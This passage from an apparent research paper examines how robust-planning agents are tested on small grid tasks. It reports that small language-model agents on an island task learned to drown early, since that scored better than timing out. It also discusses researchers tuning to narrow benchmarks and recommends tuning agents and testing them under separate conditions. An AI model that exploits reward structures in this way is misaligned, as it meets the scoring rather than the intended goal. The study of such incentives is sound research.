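The island task gives the best evidence that a mechanism seen on small grids can carry over to other settings. The agent has to reach a goal without touching the surrounding water, which ends the episode. All the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. The rewards encouraged the mistake, because drowning early brings a smaller penalty than wandering until the time limit, which scores −50. Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged −2.1, which fits drowning on the second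 move with no penalty beyond the one for each step. The undiscounted rover had the same incentive to crash, although it is a point on a grid and this agent is a language model. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model overcame this incentive and reached the goal.

The argument against small grids is that a researcher can fit an algorithm to a grid with a single adjustable number. Gu and colleagues complain that robust agents are often tested in one-off environments that may be "narrow or over-fitted to the proposed algorithms". The 2019 rover comparison is consistent with this complaint, since one list of failure probabilities was enough to keep the robust agent in its corner.

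More recently, Dam and colleagues compared several uncertainty sets on Frozen Lake. Sets based on χ² divergence or on Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between outcomes, did better than both ordinary tree search and a set based on total variation. How well robust planning appears to work in this test therefore depends on how the planner measures distance. Dam and colleagues single out the Wasserstein set's 58% success rate when the planner expected a slip probability of 0.3 and the real one was 0.1. The ice was less slippery than the planner had assumed, so this result is not evidence of protection against unexpected danger.

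The minimal check is also conditional, since a failure on a grid predicts failure elsewhere only if its cause is present there. The incentive to crash is present wherever the penalty for crashing is small and the penalty for waiting is large. Other causes may be absent elsewhere, such as miscounting a column in a text map or training a network on too few lava maps for it to handle new ones.

Authors may still be tempted to tune when they use a larger suite. It gives them more tasks, disturbances and noise levels to choose from, and they can report only the favourable ones. Tuning agents under one set of conditions and testing them under another helps with a suite of any size. Kenton and colleagues did this with their maps. A rover experiment could do the same by fixing every agent's settings on one map and one range of slip probabilities, then testing on maps and slip rules that the agents'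 designers had not seen.
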